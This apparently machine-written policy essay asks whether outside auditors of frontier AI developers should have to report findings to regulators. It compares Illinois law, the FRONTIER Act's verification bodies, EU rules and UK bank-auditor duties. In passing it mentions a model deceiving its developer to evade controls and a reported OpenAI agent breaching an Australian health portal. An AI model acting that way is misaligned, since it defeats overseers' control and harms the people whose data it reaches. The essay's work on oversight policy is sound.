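# Should AI Auditors Have to Report Serious Findings to Regulators?

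## What is a duty to report to the regulator?

A direct reporting duty is a legal obligation on an auditor to tell a public authority about certain findings, whether or not the audited company agrees. Auditors of banks and of listed companies have such duties in several countries. An AI auditor (an outside organisation that checks an AI developer's systems, safeguards or compliance using non-public information) normally reports to the developer that hired it, and the developer decides who else learns of the findings.

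Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, has told a state agency that a filter keeps its newest model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor checks the company's configuration records and finds that the filter has never run for business customers. The auditor asks management to correct the statement. Management refuses because the engineers plan to extend the filter next quarter and it considers the statement close enough to the truth. No one has been harmed, but the auditor now knows that the agency is relying on a false statement. It has to work out whether it must tell the agency, whether it may, or whether it has promised not to.

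### Who hires the auditor, and on what terms

In most arrangements, the company under audit (the client) chooses and pays the auditor. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing regimes in nine industries. They distinguish client-selected auditors from public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, and a company's internal auditors. Drawing on the auditing literature, they write that client-selected auditors have a flexible supply of staff but also an incentive to be lenient, because they want the client to select them again.

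Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, leaves the choice to the client. From 2028, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality requirements.

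The public can rarely see the wording of such requirements, because the contracts are themselves confidential. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reprints parts of the agreements that the company's outside assessors sign. One clause defines confidential information to include whatever the assessor learns about OpenAI during the work, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The assessor may not disclose any of it to others, and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. OpenAI says it reviews the research to protect confidential information and check facts, and several assessors have published reports after such a review. Still, if the auditor in the invented case had signed these terms, its finding about the filter would be the client's confidential information as soon as the auditor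 wrote it down.

### Six arrangements

An auditor's finding can reach a public authority by several routes, or not at all. The routes below are ordered from weakest to strongest, where a stronger route makes the authority less dependent on the client's cooperation.

1. The client alone gets the report. Example: an assessor tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and delivers its findings to the developer, which files them.
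2. The client forwards a redacted copy. Example: under the Illinois Act the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to send a redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.
3. The authority may demand the full report. Example: an agency that doubts the statement about the filter orders the developer to hand over the auditor's report uncut.
4. The auditor files the full report. Example: a law obliges the auditor to send the agency the same signed report that it sends to the client, on the same day.
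5. The auditor has a right to report. Example: a law provides that an auditor who tells the agency about the filter, honestly and on reasonable grounds, breaches no duty to the client.
6. The auditor has a direct reporting duty. Example: under a licensing statute that an Attorney General's Chambers publishes, an auditor who discovers evidence of certain contraventions must report it in writing to the regulator and to the licensee within seven days.

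Illinois officials may ask the developer for access to the auditor's report, but they are not entitled to the full text. The developer may redact their copy, as well as the published version, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes from the published version, as far as those concerns permit. Illinois therefore ranks one step lower on this list than it would if officials were entitled to the full text.

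Even a real power to demand the full report helps only if the authority thinks to use it. In the filter case, the agency has a reassuring statement on file and no particular reason to doubt it.

The ranking is rough near the top. An auditor that must file every full report has no discretion about what to pass on, which is a strength, but the report arrives on the audit's schedule, perhaps months after the finding, and covers only what was in the audit's scope. A right to report lets the auditor report a finding the same day, but it leaves the decision to a firm that the client pays. Someone who cared more about speed than certainty could reasonably rank the right higher or lower than this list does, depending on how likely they think auditors are to use it.

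A direct reporting duty doesn't cover everything an auditor notices. Each law has a trigger, which is the kind of finding, and the degree of belief in it, that sets off the duty. The statute in the last example has two triggers. The first is evidence that the licensee has contravened particular sections. The second is any matter that, in the auditor's opinion, materially harms the licensee's financial position, so it requires the auditor's judgement rather than proof. The duty on UK bank auditors and section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which can require auditors to report a company's uncorrected illegal acts, each define their triggers differently.

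### May report, must report

An auditor with a right to report can lawfully keep quiet about the filter, while one with a duty to report breaks the law by keeping quiet. If an auditor with only a right reports the filter, the client knows it chose to and can hire another auditor next year. An auditor with a duty can tell the client on the first day of the engagement that the law requires it to report, and when it does report, it can truthfully say that it had no choice.

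A duty to report and a right to report also have different effects under the contracts that auditors sign today. Another of the clauses that OpenAI reprints lets a party that receives confidential information make disclosures "required by law or court order". That exception would cover a report made under a direct reporting duty but not one made under a mere right, because the law would permit the second report without requiring it. For a right to be useful to an auditor under such a contract, the legislature has to add a good-faith protection, a rule that an auditor who reports honestly and on reasonable grounds breaches no duty to the client.

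The exception also requires the party making the disclosure to try to limit it, to seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and to let the other side take part in the proceeding. These conditions seem written for subpoenas. They would be hard to apply when an auditor has seven days to write to a regulator and the client objects, so a legislature that wanted prompt reports would probably want to state that the duty overrides any contract.

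### What the duty is not

Laws on frontier AI already require some safety information to go to the authorities, but a direct reporting duty would do more than repeat it.

Developers report their own incidents, and they judge whether one has occurred. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the time limits, which are 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in all three if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois defines a critical safety incident as one of four events: access to or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to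 provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A filter that has never run is none of these, so the developer in the invented case could comply with every incident-reporting rule and the agency would still not know about the filter.

Whistleblowers are insiders. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers there must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give the employee who reported monthly updates, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. These rules protect an employee's choice to report, which is close to a right to report. An engineer who knew about the filter might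 use that protection, or might stay silent to keep the job. A direct reporting duty would fall on an outside firm as part of its ordinary work and would not depend on anyone's willingness to risk a career.

Publishing audit results differs from reporting to the authority in audience and timing. An Illinois developer must put a high-level summary and a redacted report on its website within the same 30 days. Readers have to take somebody's word about what was redacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Even if a developer publishes a great deal, the authority may not learn the one fact it needs. Under a direct reporting duty, an auditor would give the authority a full account of the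 point at issue in private, and would not have to publish anything.

### Who audits frontier AI now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that best fits this subject. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, as the auditor did with the filter. Besides querying the model, an auditor with deep access may be able to read internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff.

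Brundage and colleagues report that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist when they surveyed the field at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access to models as any customer. A few had more under custom contracts, whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw, and they depended on the companies' goodwill for that access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues want the client's board and relevant executives to receive the full audit report, and regulators to receive it "in some cases". Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, but these testers are themselves public bodies.

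For its pilot in February and March 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised on the structure of the pilot and the negotiation of the agreements behind it, which suggests that the access rested on negotiated terms. In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

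Contracts still mostly govern access to a frontier developer's secrets, at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028 and auditors there gain a statutory claim to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. Evaluators have developed working habits to keep those secrets. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and under the policy they must not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. The policy is meant to prevent leaks, and a developer would be unlikely to open its systems to an evaluator without something like it. A direct reporting duty would require these same people to report certain findings to the government, even though they had learned them in confidence.

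### The main argument on each side

The argument for the duty is that an auditor with deep access can check a developer's statements against its records, while the regulator has only the statements and whatever documents the developer sends. If the auditor is not allowed to report a serious finding, the regulator could keep relying on a statement the auditor has already found to be false.

The argument against a duty to report is that it could leave auditors with less to report. Much of what an auditor learns comes from clients granting more access than the law requires and volunteering problems that the auditor might not find alone. A client may stop doing both if it knows its auditor must report to the government.

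## Do any AI laws make auditors report to the authorities?

No law now in force in the United States or the European Union requires the outside auditor of a frontier model to report a dangerous finding to a public authority. One bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require this of the largest developers' auditors. The other laws, bills and pledges either leave reporting to the developer or don't provide for it. They differ mainly in how soon the authority receives the findings and how much of the auditor's text the developer may remove first.

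### Developers report on themselves

The shortest deadlines in frontier AI law apply to developers' reports of their own incidents. California's SB 53 has required these reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) will require them from 1 January 2027. After discovering an incident, developers have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that developers must also send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers write both kinds of report, and auditors have no part in either.

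In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice* (2025), which providers may sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to make a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death, and fifteen on serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

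The code gives outside evaluators a small role. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and includes any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as the evaluators' confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office may therefore read an evaluator's own words, but it gets them from the signatory, which can also hold the evaluator to confidentiality under a contract like the one OpenAI reprints.

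Months can pass before a government learns of a breach by an AI agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

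It isn't clear that any of the deadlines above would have helped. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, and it sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That law probably didn't require a report anyway, because California, like Illinois, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to the EU. None of these rules sets a deadline for telling the Australian government.

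Whether an auditor would have made a difference depends on why the three months passed. If OpenAI had not noticed the breach, an auditor reading the agent's activity logs might have found it sooner. If OpenAI had noticed but was slow to tell anyone, an auditor who knew could have written to the government, if a law required or allowed it. Either way, an auditor would have had to be reviewing those logs between June and September, and a direct reporting duty in American law would most likely have sent the report to an American agency. The case is therefore good evidence that governments can't count on developers to report promptly, but much weaker evidence that a duty on auditors would have prevented the delay.

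### Illinois: the developer edits the officials' copy

Illinois is so far the only US state to require outside audits of frontier AI. The bill passed easily, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, the auditor must report on whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and recommend improvements. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to send the state a redacted version.

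DLA Piper reads the Act as giving no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The text supports this reading, because the developer may redact even what it shows to officials who ask for access. Those officials therefore get little beyond what the developer already had to send. California's SB 1047, which the state's legislature passed in 2024, offered an earlier model for stronger wording. Its clause on the Attorney General's access used the word "unredacted".

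An Illinois developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. That would be an odd requirement if no official could ever see the report, so it probably exists for use in litigation. An Attorney General who sued a developer for breaking the Act could presumably seek the full report as evidence. This would help officials prove a case against a company they already suspected, but it would not help officials who had no suspicions.

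Even an honest redaction can keep a serious finding from the state. In the invented case, the auditor finds that a filter against biological weapons has never run for business customers. Publishing that would tell anyone who wanted help making such weapons which product to buy, so the developer would have a good public-safety reason to black it out of the version on its website. The Illinois Act also lets the developer black out the same passage in the state's copy, so an official could lawfully be given a report without its most important finding.

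The other weakness is that the audit is annual and the Act gives the auditor no separate way to report urgent findings. If the auditor found the dead filter early, the state might not hear of it until the auditor had finished the report and the developer had used its 30 days.

### Two bills that would open the full report

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have solved the redaction problem but not the timing problem. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2026. As in Illinois, the developer would have published a redacted report and sent that version to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, so we can infer little from the veto about how the audit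 clause would have fared alone.

A New York bill, S10373, has the same right of inspection and would also require a public summary of the audit, which makes officials more likely to use that right. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces the text, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026. A large developer would hire a "third party verifier" every year and let the state's AI office or the Attorney General inspect the unredacted report when they asked. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing. The summary would have to leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the verifier would decide how to word it.

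A summary in the auditor's own words could give an agency that suspected nothing a reason to demand the full report. In the filter case, the verifier could hardly publish the details, for the same reason the developer could justify redacting them. But it could write in its summary that one of the developer's statements to the state did not match its findings.

The bill would require the verifier's report to assess whether anything the developer has told the public, the state or another government body about catastrophic risk is inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The report would also have to assess whether the developer's earlier redactions were permissible, a job that no one has in Illinois. One reason to rely on outsiders, according to the sponsor's memo, is that the Attorney General's office may lack the resources to investigate every company the law covers.

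Still, the verifier would have no duty to contact the state, and 60 days is a long time if the problem is urgent. S10373 and an identical Assembly bill, A11636, were still in committee in November 2026. Each lapses when the legislative session ends at the end of the year unless both houses pass it first.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have auditors write directly to the government, but only about some developers. Under the bill, a developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Both must hire an auditor once a year. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce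 for AI Security.

The yearly audit is much like the one in Illinois. The auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" are among the permitted grounds for redaction, and these clearly include a filter against biological weapons.

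Two clauses conflict on whether the Under Secretary sees the full text. The first requires the developer to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the redacted audit report on request. The second requires a developer that redacts something it publishes to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The developer has to publish the audit report, so the second clause seems to cover it, in which case the Under Secretary would get the full report but the Attorney General would not. A developer that objected would argue that the first clause should prevail because it deals specifically with audit reports. The drafters could settle this in a sentence and ought to, because it determines whether officials could see an auditor's full findings about any developer below the "very large" threshold.

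### What an IVO must send

Section 5 of the bill sets much stricter rules for the IVO, which must submit an assessment report at least every six months, and more often if it judges that the risks call for it. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the bill gives the developer no chance to redact the government's copy. The IVO must identify any failure or material weakness in how the developer controls catastrophic risk, recommend corrections, and describe any material limits on its access. A senior officer of the IVO signs the report to certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material.

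Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, so the Under Secretary has both the finding and the developer's response to it.

Between regular reports, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days, again directly with both recipients at once, if it determines from new information or changes in a model that one of its earlier conclusions no longer holds. This covers findings that the developer was controlling the risk acceptably and recommendations that would no longer be adequate. The duty also applies if something the developer told the Under Secretary in its account of a previous assessment is no longer accurate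 or is materially misleading.

The shortest deadline is for emergencies. If the IVO determines that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary may then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. Referring ordinary violations of section 5 is optional. Under the bill, the IVO "may refer any violation" to the Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who have opted in.

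Suppose the developer with the dead filter is very large and described the filter to the Under Secretary in its answer to the last assessment. Once the IVO determines that the description is misleading, it has seven days to report this to the developer, even if management plans to extend the filter next quarter. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The developer must pass both to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report, so the whole process takes at most four weeks. In Illinois, the same finding could wait until the auditor finishes its annual report.

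The result is less certain if the false description appeared elsewhere, such as in the report a developer publishes when it releases a model, because the clause on misleading statements covers only the developer's answers to earlier assessments. The IVO would then have to report only if the filter's failure overturned one of the IVO's own conclusions. It well might, but an IVO that had never relied on the filter could wait for its next six-monthly report.

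An IVO that is reluctant to upset the client that retains it can also delay the start of the seven days, because they run from when it "determines" that something has changed. The problem would still have to appear in the bill's next regular report, within six months at most.

### What the states would receive

State attorneys general can opt in to receive the IVO's assessment reports, supplemental reports and referrals. The bill is unclear about whether they would see the assessment reports in full. Elsewhere in section 5, the developer must send a redacted copy to the states that have opted in, and only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General may inspect unredacted reports and their supporting materials.

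The bill does not, however, require the developer to publish supplemental reports or send anyone a redacted version, so a state that opted in would presumably receive what the IVO wrote. The public would not see these reports, because everything the Under Secretary receives under section 5 is exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests.

### How the licence rewards reporting

The bill's fines apply to developers, but an IVO that doesn't make the required reports risks losing the licence it needs to work under the Act. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to meet its obligations under section 5, which include making these reports.

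The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO can avoid this only by showing that it identified the failure in an assessment report or supplemental report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them.

Both kinds of report go to the Under Secretary, so warning the client privately would not protect an IVO's licence. An IVO that left a serious problem out of its report as a favour to the client would risk its whole business if the client didn't fix the problem in time. That seems a better incentive than a fine for failing to report, since the regulator may never discover that the auditor knew. Here the regulator doesn't need to prove what the auditor knew. If the failure comes to light and no report mentioned it, the IVO loses its licence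 whether it concealed the problem or missed it.

The same rule could produce too many reports. An IVO is safer if it has written down every conceivable weakness, and an Under Secretary who receives hundreds of them may miss the one that matters. The requirement that recommended corrections be adequate partly guards against this, because a bare list of weaknesses would not protect the IVO, but the IVO would still have reason to make the list long.

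### Where the bill stands, and two other drafts

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one of those colleagues, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session on the text and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

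Even if the bill passed tomorrow, the first IVO report would not appear for some time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to retain an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed.

The FRONTIER Act turns one part of a broader proposal into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan released that proposal, a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act," in June 2026, and it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft already included licensed IVOs. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes its audits as twice-yearly, the minimum in the later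 bill.

The bill keeps some of the override of state laws. According to the tracking service BillTrack50, it would displace those that put new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so the Illinois audits would probably end. For a very large developer, replacing Illinois's rules with the federal ones would considerably strengthen reporting to government. For a developer that Illinois covers but that is only "large" under the federal bill, the change would replace one redacted annual report with another, and officials might gain only the Under Secretary's disputed unredacted copy.

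Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It also reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after the company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its language on state laws. Without licensing, the government would lose the FRONTIER Act's main way to pressure an auditor who stays silent, which is the power to revoke the auditor's licence. A legislature that wanted a reporting duty without licences would have to enforce it in some other way, such as fines or a ban on further audits.

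### The White House accord

Meanwhile, the companies these bills would cover have voluntarily accepted outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with four "layers" of controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

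The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment, under which an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A competent auditor with that brief ought to find the fault in the filter case, because a filter that has never run for business customers is not operating as intended.

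The finding would then go to the company's board. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the last layer is an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the internal and external auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems. This is better than having auditors report only to the managers responsible for the problem, since independent directors can overrule those managers. But the accord doesn't provide for sending the reports to anyone in government. Its list of those whose confidence the controls should earn consists of each company, its customers and the public, and leaves out regulators.

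The deadlines that the companies agreed with the White House in December don't change this. Besides hiring an external auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, Stan reports. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. None of these steps involves sending an auditor's findings to the government. A company could share a finding with the White House task force, whose officials agreed the dates with the companies, but that would be its own choice, as it was before the accord.

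The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. If Congress did so without requiring that audit findings go to a government body, companies would have to undergo audits, but officials would still learn only what the companies chose to tell them.

### Two European audit systems

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI assessors to report to an authority whether or not the client agrees. Article 45 applies to notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities designate to certify certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A notified body must inform the authority that designated it whenever it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also tell other notified bodies about certain refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder for a company that has failed one assessment to go to another assessor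 without that assessor knowing.

This is a direct reporting duty, but it applies to decisions about certificates, not to dangerous findings themselves. Under Article 44, a notified body that finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets. If the company meets the deadline, the certificate stands and the notified body has nothing to report under Article 45, so an authority might never learn of the fault, even if it had made the system unsafe for a year.

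Frontier models also fall outside Article 45. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the AI Office enforces and which gives no role to notified bodies. A company that builds a high-risk product on such a model might need a certificate for the product, but the notified body would assess the product, not the lab that developed the model.

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer in form to frontier AI auditing, though it covers online platforms. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 42 requires the platform to send the audit report to the Commission and to its national regulator without undue delay. The platform may remove confidential or sensitive material from the public version, but it must give the regulators the complete report and explain what it removed.

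The Digital Services Act keeps trade secrets in audit reports from the public but not from the regulator, and Illinois could have done the same. The need to protect a developer's trade secrets and hide its weak spots is a good reason to keep parts of a report off the internet, but a much weaker one for withholding them from the officials who enforce the law.

The platform still passes the auditor's findings to the Commission, and the auditor has no duty to report anything between annual reports. But when the Commission investigates a suspected infringement, Article 67 lets it demand information directly from the audit firm. It needs a suspicion first, which the annual report can provide, since the Commission receives it in full without having to ask.

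### The regimes side by side

The table sorts the regimes by the six arrangements from the previous section, which range from only the client receiving the report to the auditor having to report directly to the authorities.

| Regime and status | Who tells the authority, and when | Whose words | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in California (in force), New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | The developer, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two | The developer's | None of the six; these rules give auditors no role |
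| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The signatory, within 2 to 15 days for incidents; evaluators' reports accompany its report on a new model | The signatory's, with any evaluators' reports attached | Client forwards the report, as far as confidentiality allows |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody | The auditor's, to the company's board committee | Client alone gets the report |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | The developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | The auditor's, after the developer's redactions | Client forwards a redacted copy |
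| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit of large developers (bill) | The developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | The auditor's, after redactions; the Under Secretary may be entitled to the full text | Client forwards a redacted copy, or possibly the full one |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, in redacted form; in full if the Attorney General asks | The auditor's | Authority may demand the full report |
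| New York S10373 (bill) | The developer, if officials ask; the verifier publishes a summary within 60 days | The verifier's | Authority may demand the full report |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force, for platforms) | The platform, without undue delay after the audit | The auditor's, complete | Stronger than a power to demand the full report, weaker than filing by the auditor |
| EU AI Act, Article 45 (for certain high-risk systems) | The notified body, when it decides on a certificate | The notified body's | Direct reporting duty, for certificate decisions only |
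| FRONTIER Act, IVOs for very large developers (bill) | The IVO, every 6 months, within 7 days of certain determinations, and within 72 hours if catastrophic risk is imminent | The IVO's, complete | Auditor files the full report, has a right to refer violations, and has a direct reporting duty |

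## How does the duty on UK bank auditors work?

British bank auditors already have the kind of duty that the FRONTIER Act would give the auditors of the largest AI developers. An auditor who reasonably believes that a bank may have broken an important rule, or may fail, must tell the regulator, and the bank cannot stop them. At first, auditors had only a right to report, which Parliament gave them after a bank failed in 1984. After another bank failed in 1991, ministers decided that this right wasn't enough.

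### From a right to a duty

When Johnson Matthey Bankers collapsed in 1984, the Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, bought it for £1 and took on its liabilities. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011), the Bank of England had supervised the firm badly, and the firm's auditors, Arthur Young, had also done their job inadequately. The Bank of England sued Arthur Young for negligence, and Arthur Young paid a substantial sum to settle.

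An official inquiry in 1985 recommended that supervisors and bank auditors talk regularly, and that Parliament remove the confidentiality rules that hindered this. Many auditors feared that talking to the supervisor would breach their duty to the client. The Banking Act 1987 therefore protected any auditor who gave the supervisor confidential information to improve supervision. It also gave the Treasury a reserve power to make disclosure compulsory if auditors still kept quiet.

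The next, much larger failure was that of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). In June 1991, its auditor, Price Waterhouse, gave the Bank of England a report that revealed the largest fraud in banking history, and the Bank closed BCCI that summer. Lord Justice Bingham, a senior judge, then investigated how the British authorities had supervised BCCI. According to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's summary in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, Bingham found that the June report would not have surprised the Bank if Price Waterhouse had told it about the elements of the fraud more plainly and fully as they emerged. He also found that the Bank should have more vigorously pursued the leads it was given.

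The Independent reported that Price Waterhouse's auditors met the Bank's head of banking supervision between January and April 1990 to raise concerns from their audit. Price Waterhouse's senior partner said the Bingham report showed that the firm had acted "promptly, properly and professionally". But Bingham's terms of reference did not ask him to judge how the auditors had carried out their duties, so his report could hardly establish whether they had acted properly.

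Until then, auditors had only professional guidance on when to speak to the Bank. A committee of MPs, and later Bingham, recommended a statutory duty, which the Chancellor accepted in October 1992. The government also wanted to extend the duty to the auditors of building societies, insurers and other financial firms. The accounting bodies supported the idea in principle.

BCCI is only partial evidence for a duty to report. It showed that auditors who are free to report concerns may still tell the supervisor too little, too late. But Bingham also found that the Bank of England had relied on the auditors "to an excessive extent", and a duty on auditors cannot make a supervisor follow up on what they report.

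### What the statute provides

The current law, in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, applies to auditors of "authorised persons", meaning firms with permission to do regulated financial business, so it covers insurers and investment firms as well as banks. Auditors report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Some reports go to the Bank of England itself.

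Under section 342, a firm's auditor "does not contravene any duty" merely by giving a regulator information or an opinion about something the auditor learned in that role, if the auditor acts in good faith and reasonably believes the material is relevant to the regulator's functions. The protection applies whether or not the regulator asked for the material.

The section then lets the Treasury prescribe circumstances in which the auditor must report. The right to report is wider than this duty, because information can be relevant to a regulator without being important enough to require a report. An auditor who can't decide whether a matter must be reported can therefore report it anyway without breaching confidentiality. This removes the main legal reason for staying silent, but the auditor may still fear losing the client.

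If the client is a bank or an investment firm, the auditor must disclose a compulsory report to the firm's management body at the same time as sending it to the regulator, unless there are compelling reasons not to.

Section 343 deals with companies that have close links to an authorised firm, such as its parent or a subsidiary. If the same audit firm audits a bank and the bank's unregulated parent, it may learn from the parent's books that the parent can't repay a large loan from the bank. The audit firm's duty to report to the bank's regulator covers that information, even though the firm learned it while working for the parent. If a different firm audits the parent, that firm has no duty to tell the bank's regulator, so a group that divides its audits between firms narrows the duty.

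Under section 344, an auditor who resigns, or whom the client removes or declines to reappoint, must notify the regulator without delay. The notice must describe any matter connected with the departure that the auditor thinks the regulator should know about, or state that there is none. Without this rule, an auditor could avoid making an awkward report by resigning quietly, or a client could prevent one by changing auditors. *Auditors’ obligations to report to the FCA* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), notes that the main duty also continues after the appointment ends.

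### The triggers

Regulation 2 of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* lists the circumstances in which an auditor must report:

1. The auditor reasonably believes that the firm has broken, is breaking or may have broken a regulatory requirement, and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers.
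2. The auditor reasonably believes that what it knows or thinks may be of material significance to whether the firm meets, and will go on meeting, the threshold conditions. These are the minimum standards for keeping its authorisation, and they include having managers who are competent and honest.
3. The auditor reasonably believes that the firm is not a going concern, may not be one, or may cease to be one. In other words, the firm may not be able to stay in business.
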